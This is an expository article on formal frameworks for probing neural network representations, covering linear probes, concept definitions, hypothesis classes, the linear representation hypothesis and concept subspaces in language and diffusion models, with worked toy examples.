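# Formal frameworks for probing the hidden layers of generative models: concepts, probes and hypothesis classes

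## What is probing, and what does a formal framework for it specify?

Probing is a way to find out what information a trained neural network carries inside it. An investigator picks a concept, which is a property that people can recognise in the network's input, such as a text being in French. The investigator then trains a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. If the probe also does well on texts outside its training set, those numbers carry information about the concept. Probes began as a research tool, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes them as now standard and increasingly used to monitor models for toxicity, truthfulness or deception.

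The networks discussed here are generative models, which produce new text, images or other data resembling their training data. Ontario Tech University's *Probabilistic Models* (2026), a course lesson, treats such a model as a probability distribution over data and contrasts it with a discriminative model. A spam filter, for example, is discriminative because it takes an email and outputs the probability that it is spam. Generative models include language models; diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step; and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a random vector into an image in a single pass.

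A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers, and the numbers they produce are activations. For an input $x$, a chosen hidden layer produces a vector of activations $h(x)$, called the representation of $x$ at that layer. In a large language model, this vector typically has thousands of coordinates. If $f$ is the whole model and $g$ is the part after the chosen layer, then $f(x) = g(h(x))$.

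### One experiment, step by step

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a language model's middle layers carry the concept "this text is in French". She first freezes the model, so its weights stay fixed throughout. Anything the probe finds was then either already in the activations or came from the probe itself.

Next she collects activations and reduces them to a single vector, a step the notation $h(x)$ doesn't show. In the notation of *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, which are words or pieces of words, and layer $\ell$ outputs one vector per token, $e_1^\ell, \dots, e_N^\ell$. A text of forty tokens therefore yields forty vectors, but the probe needs one. The paper's probes are trained either on the last vector, $e_N^\ell$, which encodes information from the whole text up to that point, or on the average of all $N$.

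A person, a rule or another model then labels each text 1 (French) or 0 (not French). Poorly chosen negative examples, the texts labelled 0, can ruin the experiment. If all the French texts are recipes and all the others are news reports, a probe that detects recipes will score perfectly. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), which studies the open model Llama-3.1-8B, guards against this by matching its negative examples to its positive ones. The positives are prompts that evoke the concept, and the negatives are prompts with similar meaning that leave it out. The negatives include "hard negatives", which overlap with the positives as much as possible without containing the concept. For French, the matched texts might be the same news items in French and in English, with many French names in the English ones.

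Now she trains the probe. The simplest common choice, and the one in that Llama experiment, is

$$q(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ holds one weight per coordinate of the representation, $b$ is a constant, and the logistic function $\sigma$ squashes the result into a number between 0 and 1. This is a linear probe. With 2,000 labelled texts she might use 1,600 to find values of $w$ and $b$ that bring the outputs close to the labels, and keep 400 aside. If the probe then classifies 380 of the 400 correctly, its held-out accuracy is 95%. She can repeat all this at every layer, as the Llama experiment does, because a concept can show up strongly in the middle of a network and fade towards the end.

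The 95% is evidence only that some weighted sum of this layer's activations separates French from non-French texts, for texts like these. It doesn't show whether the model uses that weighted sum. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) classes probing as a correlational analysis, good for generating hypotheses that other experiments must then confirm. It places probing under "concept-based interpretability", which starts from a list of concepts and looks for parts of the network that match. Reverse engineering works in the opposite order, taking the network apart first and then working out what the parts do. One drawback of starting from a list is that a probe can only find what somebody thought to look for.

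### Where the method came from

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical survey of the method, tentatively traces probing to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues. Both papers used classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from static word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named such classifiers "probes" and proposed them as a general tool for examining deep networks.

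Their networks were image classifiers, not generative models. At each hidden layer $k$ they fitted

$$h_k \mapsto \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b),$$

the many-class version of the linear probe above (softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one). They blocked the training signal from flowing back into the network, so that measuring could not alter the thing measured, and they compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

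On ResNet-50, an image classification network, probe error fell almost steadily with depth. A probe at the input misclassified 99% of validation images. The error was 94% after the first of the network's sixteen blocks, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last, with one tiny reversal along the way. Some of this trend may come from the size of the probes' inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel of a layer into one number, and the number of channels grows from 256 in the early blocks to 2,048 in the last ones, so the later probes had more numbers to work with. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all have 1,024 channels, so input size can't explain the whole trend.

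The data processing inequality is a basic theorem of information theory that a quantity computed from $Y$ alone cannot contain more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. Each layer is computed only from the layer before, so the last layer contains no more information about whether a photograph shows a lion than the raw pixels do. Yet a linear probe does far better on the last layer. Alain and Bengio conclude that the information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use with depth. They compare a lion represented as hexadecimal code with a picture of one; the code contains more information, but only the picture would help a person in time. They also found that layers can help before training. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random weights reduced the probes' test error from 8% to 2%.

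They proposed using probes to ask one question at many places in a network: "Is there any information about factor \_\_\_\_ present in this part of the model?" The blank is for the concept, but the question also leaves several other things unspecified.

### What has to be fixed

Belinkov's survey supplied the notation that much of the field can be translated into. A model $f: x \mapsto \hat{y}$, the original model, comes out of training on an original dataset $\mathcal{D}_O$. Its representation of $x$ at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$. A probing classifier $g: f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$ maps representations to a property $z$, and the investigator trains and scores it on a probing dataset $\mathcal{D}_P$ of inputs with property labels. In Belinkov's example $f$ judges whether a text is positive or negative in sentiment while $g$ predicts parts of speech. The result of the experiment is a number,

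$$\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P).$$

The four arguments are the useful part of this formula. People tend to quote the number as a fact about $f$, and it depends on the probe and on two datasets as well. (Belinkov's $g$ is the probe. In the split $f(x) = g(h(x))$ above, $g$ is the rest of the model, and the probe is $q$.)

This notation is nearly enough to state an experiment, but it lacks two symbols needed to prove anything about probes in general. One is for the set of probes that training could have produced, not just the one it did produce. The other is for the population that the finite datasets come from. Belinkov discusses the second gap in words, as the problem that datasets are imperfect proxies for tasks. A framework that fills both gaps has the following parts.

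| Part | Symbol | In the French experiment | In Belinkov's notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, cut at a layer | $f(x) = g(h(x))$ | a language model, a middle layer, one vector per text | $f$ and $f_l$ |
| Input distribution | $P$ | news items, half of them in French | none |
| Concept | $c$ | 1 if the text is in French, otherwise 0 | $z$ |
| Hypothesis class | $\mathcal{Q}$ | all linear probes | none; only the single probe $g$ |
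| Loss | $\ell$ | a penalty for wrong or unsure predictions | PERF, for the final score |
| Sample | $S$ | 2,000 labelled texts, 1,600 of them for training | $\mathcal{D}_P$ |

With these in hand, the quantity that a probing experiment is after can be written down. The expected loss of a probe $q$ is

$$L(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\ell\big(q(h(x)),\, c(x)\big)\big],$$

the average penalty over inputs from $P$, and the quantity of interest is $\inf_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} L(q)$, the lowest loss that probes in $\mathcal{Q}$ can reach or approach. "The layer represents $c$" then means, on this definition, that this lowest loss is small, or at least clearly smaller than a probe could manage without seeing the representation. An investigator never observes it directly. She observes how one trained probe did on a finite held-out sample, which is an estimate of that probe's loss and so, apart from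 sampling error, no better than the best in the class. A poor score therefore has two explanations: no probe in $\mathcal{Q}$ can read the concept from this layer, or good probes exist and training missed them. For linear probes with the usual training loss, as Alain and Bengio point out, the optimisation problem is convex and has no false minima to get stuck in. Too little data can still lead to the wrong probe.

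Each row of the table can change the answer. Specifying the representation, for example, takes more than a layer number. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which measures environmental, social and governance themes in text, assumes that the concept is present in the activations as a direction. Its experiments vary two design choices: how to get that direction from labelled activations, and how to reduce a sentence's many vectors to one. The second choice matters formally because the equation $f(x) = g(h(x))$ holds for a layer's complete output, all $N$ token vectors. Averaging them gives the probe a vector that the rest of the model never receives directly, so the stated set-up has to include the averaging.

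The input distribution matters because a probe that works on one kind of text may do worse on another. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) mainly finds that probes trained to predict whether a sentence is grammatical largely carry over to grammatical phenomena not used in training. But accuracy was still higher on the phenomenon used in training, by 14.0% on average at the critical region of the sentence and by 6.64% at the final region.

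As for the concept, Sharkey and colleagues require a definition precise enough to produce good data from. Even French, which sounds unproblematic, needs decisions. Is an English essay French if half of it consists of quotations from Baudelaire? Whoever labels the texts will settle this one way or another, and the probe will learn the labels. (Some researchers would not define a concept as a labelling of inputs in the first place.)

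A name such as "linear" may not describe the hypothesis class in enough detail. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) specifies a probe by a family of functions and a prior, which is a probability distribution over the probe's parameters before it has seen any data. The paper's example is a two-layer network whose weights have a Gaussian prior. Most investigators write down no prior, but many penalise large weights during training, which implicitly defines one. Two probes that are both reported as "linear" can therefore have different specifications.

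Of the parts of the framework, loss gets the least discussion in papers. Alain and Bengio trained their probes to minimise cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, but for many experiments they reported the plain error rate, because that is often what people care about. This is reasonable, but it means that the probe with the lowest error rate may not be the one with the lowest cross-entropy.

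Even a large sample can mislead if the split between training and test data is wrong for the question. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes an example from its own experiments, in which several copies of a language model were each fine-tuned (trained further) around a different hidden concept. Linear probes identified each copy's concept from its activations with high accuracy, even when the text it produced was unrelated to the concept. However, the split did not keep each copy's activations together, so examples from one copy could appear in both the training and test data. The probes may have detected the concepts, or some stable feature unique to each copy, so the paper claims only that the activations contain enough information to distinguish the models.

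### A framework for generative models in general

Belinkov wrote about models of language, and Alain and Bengio about image classifiers. *The Probe Paradigm* (Rege, 2024) proposes a formal framework for probing generative models in general and, according to its abstract, discusses how the framework applies to several practical models. The paper's standing is modest. It was a poster at a December 2024 NeurIPS workshop that used double-blind review but was non-archival and accepted ongoing work (SafeGenAI Workshop, *Call for Papers*, 2024). Rege's *All Publications* lists only the workshop version.

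The abstract defines its terms without formulas. Probes are "shallow binary classifiers trained on the model's representations", meant to indicate whether "human-interpretable" concepts are present. In the symbols above, a concept is most naturally a function $c$ from inputs to $\{0,1\}$, and a probe is a function $q$ from representation vectors to $\{0,1\}$. The abstract doesn't name a hypothesis class, but its results on sample complexity require one, because sample complexity is the number of labelled examples that suffice for training to pick a nearly optimal function from a given class.

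The abstract's wording fixes some parts of the framework and leaves others open. "Binary" excludes Alain and Bengio's many-class probes and Belinkov's part-of-speech tags, unless one breaks them into yes-or-no concepts. "Shallow" is less exact. A linear probe is certainly shallow and a network with one hidden layer probably is, but any theorem would need a definite cutoff. "Human-interpretable" is even harder to define mathematically. A function that assigns 1 to an arbitrary half of all possible texts has the same formal type as one that picks out the French texts, and the type doesn't show which one a person would understand. The abstract also reports worst-case limits on what probing can achieve, which Rege takes to mean that auditing a complex generative model might be hard even with full access to its internals.

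### The four-point example

A toy layer shows how much the parts of the framework matter. Its representation has two coordinates, $h(x) = (u, v)$, each $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally likely. Concept A is "the first coordinate is positive", and concept B is "the coordinates are equal".

| $u$ | $v$ | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | 1 | 0 |
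| $-1$ | $+1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | 0 | 1 |

The layer contains complete information about both concepts, since $u$ and $v$ determine both columns. A linear probe that uses the sign of $u$ always predicts A correctly. The remaining question is whether it is right to say "this layer represents B".

If the hypothesis class contains only linear probes, the claim looks doubtful. The two points where B holds are opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the other two corners. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four points correctly, for instance by outputting 1 exactly when $u + v > 1$. If the class also includes probes that multiply the coordinates, the sign of $uv$ gives B without error.

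The same linear probes can give a different result under a different loss. Measured by error rate, they could get 75% of B right. Under log loss, which scores the probabilities a probe outputs, the best linear probe (the sigmoid kind from the French experiment) gives every point a probability of exactly one half, which is no better than chance.

Changing the input distribution so that $v$ is always $+1$ also makes a linear probe for B perfect, because "the coordinates agree" and "the first coordinate is positive" then hold for the same inputs. Probing a different layer can have the same effect. If the next layer computes the product $uv$ and keeps it as a coordinate, a linear probe can read B there with no error.

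Even a large sample can hide all of this if every labelled input falls on $(+1,+1)$, with label 1, or on $(-1,+1)$, with label 0. These labels fit A and B equally well. A linear probe will learn the sign of $u$ and score 100% on held-out inputs from the same two points, whichever concept the investigator meant. But if she meant B, the probe will be wrong on every input where $v$ is $-1$.

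## How is a concept defined?

The simplest way to define a concept is as a rule that labels inputs, such as 1 for a French text and 0 for any other. Researchers also define concepts by examples, by the hidden causes of the training data, by changes to a model's output, and by subspaces of what an image model computes. French is a concept under only some of these definitions, and a text that counts as French under one can count as English under another.

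### A function on inputs

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a concept as a function

$$c: \mathcal{X} \to [0,1],$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs. A value of 1 means that the concept is present, 0 means that it is absent, and anything in between is a matter of degree. An English essay that quotes Baudelaire for half its length might get 0.5 for French. Looking for $c$ in a layer then means looking for a function $e$ of the representation, called an extractor, for which $e(h(x)) \approx c(x)$.

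They split the extractor into two steps, $e = \sigma \circ \pi$. The map $\pi$ takes the layer's vector to the part that concerns the concept, and $\sigma$ turns that part into a number between 0 and 1. In the linear probe for French, $\pi(h) = w \cdot h + b$ is a single number and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. But $\pi$ can also return many numbers. In ICE, a method for explaining image classifiers, it returns one for every location in the image, so the concept's representation is a map of where the concept shows up. (Kůr and colleagues use the word "probe" for $\pi$ alone. Here a probe is the whole of $e$.)

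This definition covers nearly any property of an input. Having an even number of letters is as much a concept as being in French. The definition assumes only that every input has a value, whether or not anyone has worked it out. The model does not determine which texts are French.

The choice of function still strongly affects the result. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), on the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, describes a well-known case in which experimenters used linear probes to read the board from the activations of a small GPT trained on records of Othello games. The probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", but 99% at the fourth of seven layers when the labels were "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move.

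Both labellings describe the same stones, and they are related in the same way as concepts A and B in the four-point example. Let $u$ be $+1$ if the stone belongs to the player to move, and let $v$ be $+1$ if it is black's turn. The stone is black exactly when $u$ and $v$ agree, which is concept B. A layer that kept $u$ and $v$ as separate coordinates would contain the colour of every stone, but a linear probe would still recover it poorly.

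### A set of labelled examples

Nobody can write down $c(x)$ for every possible text, so in practice investigators define a concept by example. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) made this into a method. To define the concept of stripes, for example, an analyst gathers a positive set $P_C$ of photos of striped objects and a negative set $N$ of random photos, then trains a linear classifier to separate the activations $\{h(x): x \in P_C\}$ from $\{h(x): x \in N\}$. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, or CAV. In the French experiment, the CAV is the probe's weight vector $w$.

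The examples fix the concept on the sample and nowhere else:

$$c(x) = 1 \text{ for } x \in P_C, \qquad c(x) = 0 \text{ for } x \in N, \qquad \text{otherwise undefined.}$$

In the four-point example, labels on $(+1,+1)$ and $(-1,+1)$ alone fit both A and B. They also fit "both coordinates are positive" and "the first coordinate is positive or the second is negative", because each of the two unlabelled points can take either label. Which of the four functions training produces depends on the hypothesis class and the training procedure.

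A concept's definition depends as much on the negative examples as on the positive ones. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a relative version of the CAV method, in which images of another specific concept replace the random negatives. If the negatives for French are all German, the resulting direction separates French from German, and we cannot predict how it would score a Spanish text.

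In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) used sets of example images to define two concepts for probing image classifiers. For "snakes", they took every training image in ImageNet's 17 snake classes and an equal number of random images without snakes. The second concept, "high-low frequencies", is a transition in the image from fine detail to smooth background. Its positive examples were the images that most strongly activated certain neurons in another network, so a neural network did the labelling. This gave only 362 images for training and 20 for validation. They note that probes might succeed on this concept simply by detecting the edges of objects, and they investigated this by running a relative version against ordinary object boundaries.

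According to a footnote in the same paper, Konz and colleagues first tried concepts from Broden, a standard collection of images with concept labels. They dropped it because probes trained on Broden did not generalise well to other ImageNet images.

Defining a concept by example, unlike writing down a rule, works for properties nobody can describe well. High-low frequency, for instance, is easier to show than to define. But this approach assumes that the two sets of examples differ in nothing else that a probe could detect more easily.

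### A hidden cause of the training text

*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) defines concepts in terms of how the texts were produced, which even a complete labelling does not record. It assumes a structural causal model $M$ of the training data, which is a graph of variables with a rule for how each one arises from its causes. Some of the variables appear in the text, and others, the latent ones, help to produce the text without appearing in it. A concept is a latent variable $v$, and its value for a text $x$ is $v_M(x)$.

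French fits this definition fairly well, because the writer's choice of language affects every word and most texts never state it. The definition also gives a reason to expect a language model to learn the concept, since working out the hidden variable makes the next word easier to predict. Jin and Rinard must assume, however, that the text and the causal model together determine the variable's value. A text consisting of the single word "table" breaks this assumption, because the word is both English and French.

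Nobody knows $M$ for real text, so Jin and Rinard built an artificial world in which $M$ is known. A robot moves around an 8-by-8 grid under programs made of five actions: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, and pick one up. They trained a language model with 350 million parameters on a million samples. Each sample contained a starting grid, a final grid, and the program of six to ten actions that leads from one to the other. The grids in between are latent, meaning that they help to explain the text but never occur in it.

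The text may not determine what those grids are. Suppose the whole corpus were one program that starts by putting down a marker and turning right. Under the ordinary rules, the robot puts a marker where it stands and then turns. Jin and Rinard give alternative rules that fit the corpus equally well: "put marker" makes the robot jump to a random location, and "turn right" makes it go back, put down a marker and then turn. The two sets of rules produce different grids after the first action but the same grid after both.

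They call such a value free. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of causal models under consideration. For a starting grid $s_0$ and a program $p$, the value of $v$ is free if there are two models $M, M' \in \mathcal{M}$, both of which could have produced the training data, with

$$v_M(s_0, p) \neq v_{M'}(s_0, p).$$

If no such pair exists, the value is bound, meaning the training data determine it. In the experiment, the grids after six to ten actions are bound because the training data include programs of those lengths with their final grids. The grids after one to five actions are free, as are those after eleven to fifteen, which occur only in the longer programs used for probing.

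Whether a variable is free depends on $\mathcal{M}$ as well as on the data. Jin and Rinard allow every acyclic causal model over their variables, including models in which the same action has different effects at steps 2 and 7. If they had allowed only models with one fixed rule per action, the grids after six and seven actions would have revealed the rule, and the early grids would be bound too.

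The same distinction applies to the concept of French. In one causal model, a writer picks a language for the whole document and sometimes quotes foreign words. In another, the writer picks a language afresh for each sentence. Either model could have produced a corpus in which each document uses only one language. But for the lines of Baudelaire in the English essay, the language in force is English under the first model and French under the second, so such a corpus doesn't determine which value is correct. A labeller who marks those lines 0 or 1 is unknowingly choosing between the two models.

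This definition is far more selective than one that treats a concept as a function on inputs. For example, it excludes having an even number of letters, which is a by-product of writing rather than a cause of it. It also raises a problem for some established concepts, such as parts of speech. To test whether a model has learned a concept, Jin and Rinard compare the true causal model with an altered one that would have produced different text. They can't see what the altered model would be for parts of speech, since it is unclear what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

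### A factor that can change by itself

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, also treat a concept as a latent variable, but place it between the context a language model reads and the next word it produces. Informally, a concept is anything about the output that can change while the rest stays the same. For example, "king" can be changed to "roi" while keeping the meaning, or to "queen" while keeping the language.

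A binary concept $W$ has counterfactual pairs $(Y(0), Y(1))$ of outputs that differ only in $W$. For English⇒French, the pairs include ("king", "roi") and ("queen", "reine"). Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. English⇒French and male⇒female are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't be switched to both French and Russian at once.

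Park and colleagues define a concept by the model's output rather than its input. For example, someone labelling texts as French (1) or not (0) would give the prompt "The French word for king is" a 0, because it is written in English. Under Park and colleagues' definition, the same prompt strongly favours French, because the next word is probably "roi".

To get from pairs to a direction, they use the last step of a language model's computation. The model turns the context $x$ into a vector $\lambda(x)$, and it has a vector $\gamma(y)$ for every word $y$ in its vocabulary. The probability of each next word is

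$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big).$$

Comparing two words cancels the constant of proportionality:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{roi} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{roi}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big).$$

For a single pair this is true of any model of this form, whatever it has learned about French. The real hypothesis is that all the pairs point the same way. $W$ has a linear representation $\bar\gamma_W$ if, for every pair,

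$$\gamma(Y(1)) - \gamma(Y(0)) = \alpha\, \bar\gamma_W \quad \text{with } \alpha > 0,$$

where $\alpha$ may vary from pair to pair. Then the log-odds of the French word over the English one are $\alpha\, \lambda(x) \cdot \bar\gamma_W$, and $\bar\gamma_W$ works as the weight vector of a linear probe.

The vector $\bar\gamma_W$ differs slightly from the weight vector that training on labelled examples would find. If French texts in the sample were mostly about men, a trained probe could use that correlation and mix some maleness into its direction. The counterfactual pairs avoid this because they change only the language. Park and colleagues suggest that this might make $\bar\gamma_W$ an ideal probe.

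### The causal inner product

People also want to use concept directions to steer a model, by adding a vector to $\lambda(x)$ so that the output switches to French. A made-up example with a vocabulary of four words, each with two coordinates, shows why the probe's direction can be the wrong one to add.

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king $(0,0)$ | queen $(1,0)$ |
| French | roi $(1,1)$ | reine $(2,1)$ |

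Going from English to French adds $(1,1)$ in both columns, and going from male to female adds $(1,0)$ in both rows, so both concepts have perfect linear representations. Adding $(1,1)$ to $\lambda(x)$ raises the log-odds of "roi" over "king" by $(1,1)\cdot(1,1) = 2$, as intended. But it also raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by $(1,1)\cdot(1,0) = 1$, so the output becomes more female as well as more French.

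Adding $(0,1)$ instead raises "roi" over "king" by 1 and leaves "queen" over "king" alone. Park and colleagues prove the general version. A steering vector $\bar\lambda_W$ for $W$ satisfies

$$\bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_W > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \bar\lambda_W \cdot \bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

for every concept $Z$ that is causally separable from $W$. So French has one direction for measuring, $(1,1)$, and another for steering, $(0,1)$.

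The two would coincide if the directions for French and female were at right angles, but the angle between them is arbitrary. For any invertible matrix $A$ and any vector $\beta$, replacing every $\gamma(y)$ by $A\gamma(y) + \beta$ and every $\lambda(x)$ by $A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$ leaves all the model's probabilities unchanged. Training depends only on those probabilities, so it does not favor one set of angles over another.

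Park and colleagues therefore choose the angles themselves. A causal inner product $\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^\top M b$ is one under which causally separable concepts are orthogonal. To find a suitable $M$ they assume that if you draw a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells you nothing about whether it is male or female. This leads them to

$$M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1},$$

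the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. In the four-word vocabulary,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma) = \tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = 4\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

French and female are now orthogonal, since $(1,1)\,M\,(1,0)^\top = 0$. $M$ maps the measuring direction $(1,1)$ to $(0,4)$, which points along the steering direction. These results are exact because the vocabulary contains each combination of language and sex once, which isn't true of a real vocabulary. The assumption also doesn't determine a unique $M$. In $d$ dimensions, $d$ numbers remain free, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for setting them.

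Once $M$ is chosen, a change of coordinates turns the inner product it defines into the ordinary dot product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes this change as $g(y) = A(\gamma(y) - \bar\gamma_0)$ and $\ell(x) = A^{-\top}\lambda(x)$, where $\bar\gamma_0$ is a constant vector. Contexts and words then share one space, and each concept has a single direction there for both measuring and steering.

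Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize the underlying point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. When the activations change coordinates by $h' = Ah$, a displacement $v$ between two activations becomes $Av$, while a probe's weight vector $w$ must become $A^{-\top}w$ to give the same readings. The two vectors are different kinds of object, even though software stores both as lists of $d$ numbers, and converting one into the other requires choosing an inner product. Yao, Li and Liu prove that in two or more dimensions no nonzero conversion respects every change of coordinates. Papers that refer to "the direction" for a concept often don't state the choice of inner product.

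### How well counterfactual pairs hold up

Park and colleagues tested their account on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts, including English⇒French and three other language pairs. For each concept, they estimated the direction from all the word pairs but one and checked whether the remaining pair lined up with it. The counterfactual pairs lined up much better than random pairs for every concept except thing⇒part. The French⇒Spanish direction also separated passages of French Wikipedia from Spanish ones, although those passages were not counterfactual pairs, while the male⇒female direction did not. When they steered the context "Long live the" towards female, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" fell out of the top five.

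They also report that most of the 27 directions are nearly orthogonal under their inner product. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lee and colleagues cite work showing that random vectors in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly orthogonal, and that a change of coordinates that evens out the covariance can make vectors nearly orthogonal without any causal separability. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that such orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it should not. The objection does not undermine the other results, because the test on held-out word pairs included random pairs as a comparison and the steering test measured the model's output.

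Not every concept comes in pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that the method needs binary concepts that show up in single tokens. Truthfulness has no such pairs, since no word is the untruthful version of another. The paper also notes that one pair can belong to several concepts. "King" and "roi" differ in language, but presumably also in how often they appeared in LLaMA-2's training data, and word frequency is another of the 27 concepts. Averaging this out takes many pairs. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the account to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal.

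The most serious restriction for probing is that the formula $\exp(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y))$ describes only the last layer. Park and colleagues say they don't address the activations of intermediate layers. Yet Lee and colleagues find that researchers tend to report the clearest linear structure in those layers, and list the reason as an open problem. The theorems therefore don't apply when an investigator probes a middle layer for French, though she can still use the idea of counterfactual pairs.

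### A subspace of a score function

Park and colleagues took their notion of a concept from work on image generation. In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) imagine a person who writes a caption for a picture. She sums up the picture in a set of variables $C$ that hold everything relevant to the caption, then writes the caption from them. A concept is any variable that $C$ determines. Whether the picture shows a mathematician is a concept, but whether pixel 14 is red is not, because people don't describe individual pixels in captions.

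A prompt doesn't have to fix a concept's value. "A person" leaves it open whether the picture shows a man or a woman, so Wang and colleagues let each prompt stand for a probability distribution $Q$ over concept values. They represent the prompt by its score,

$$s[x](y) = \nabla_y \log p(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ an image. For each image, the score gives the small change to the pixels that would most increase the image's probability under that prompt. Diffusion models learn this quantity in order to generate pictures, so it is available without further training.

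Why should concepts correspond to subspaces here? Suppose that an image consists of a part $y_Z$ that depends only on concept $Z$, a part $y_W$ that depends only on concept $W$, and a remainder that depends on neither. Probabilities of independent parts multiply, so their logarithms add, and so do the gradients of the logarithms. Subtracting the score of a fixed baseline prompt removes everything that doesn't depend on the concepts, which leaves

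$$\bar s[Q_Z Q_W] = \bar s_Z[Q_Z] + \bar s_W[Q_W].$$

Changing $Z$ alone affects only the first term. The vectors that this term can produce at an image $y$ span a subspace $\mathcal{R}_Z(y)$, and that subspace represents the concept.

If $Z$ has $L$ values, the subspace has at most $L - 1$ dimensions, because the score of a mixture of values is a weighted average of the $L$ pure scores, and the differences between such averages span at most $L - 1$ dimensions. For a concept with two values, the subspace is a line, and two prompts such as "a man" and "a woman" are enough to find it. A concept like artistic style needs more dimensions and more prompts.

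The argument fails when the image has no separate part for each concept. Wang and colleagues use the example of sex and species. A male deer has antlers and a man doesn't, so no part of the image shows sex independently of species. When they tried to change one without the other, their method failed, as the theory predicts.

The language of a caption, such as French, is not a concept for a text-to-image model under this definition, because the picture doesn't determine it. "Un chat" and "a cat" should produce the same pictures. French on a shop sign would be different because it is part of the picture. For a language model, French is a very clear concept, so a claim that "generative models represent French" needs to specify the kind of model. The mathematics doesn't transfer directly to language models either. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which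 studies why language models have linear structure, remarks that the construction relies heavily on the score. The subspace $\mathcal{R}_Z(y)$ can also change from image to image, so a probe can't learn it as a single direction to use everywhere.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

Subspaces with several dimensions also appear in language models. Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch (2025) represent a concept with several categories as a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. For example, the concept of a text's language, with the categories English, French and Russian, would be a triangle.

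Other concepts seem to lie on curves. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists circles for the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition, and concentric shapes for a token's position in a recurrent network. They count these as counterexamples to the strong claim that every feature a network uses is a direction. Yao and colleagues consider the circles compatible with linearity, because "linear" need not mean one-dimensional and a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace.

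The disagreement is partly about how to define the concept. Number the days $d = 0, \dots, 6$ and suppose that a layer places them evenly around a circle, at

$$\pi(h(x)) = \big(\cos \tfrac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin \tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\big).$$

If the concept is "this is about Wednesday", one linear probe is enough. Its weight vector points at Wednesday, which scores 1, while Tuesday and Thursday score about 0.62 and the other days less, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Wednesday. The same method works for each of the other six days. If the concept is the day itself, with Sunday next to Monday, a single direction is not enough, because projecting the circle onto a line destroys the cyclic order. Lee and colleagues propose a definition of linear representation that allows a concept to be a vector. Under this definition, the day of the week is linearly represented, with the pair of numbers above as its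 value.

The two-step extractor of Kůr and colleagues separates the plane, which belongs to $\pi$, from a yes-or-no question about Wednesday, which belongs to $\sigma$. An investigator who reports only the final score leaves out the circle that the days of the week form in that plane.

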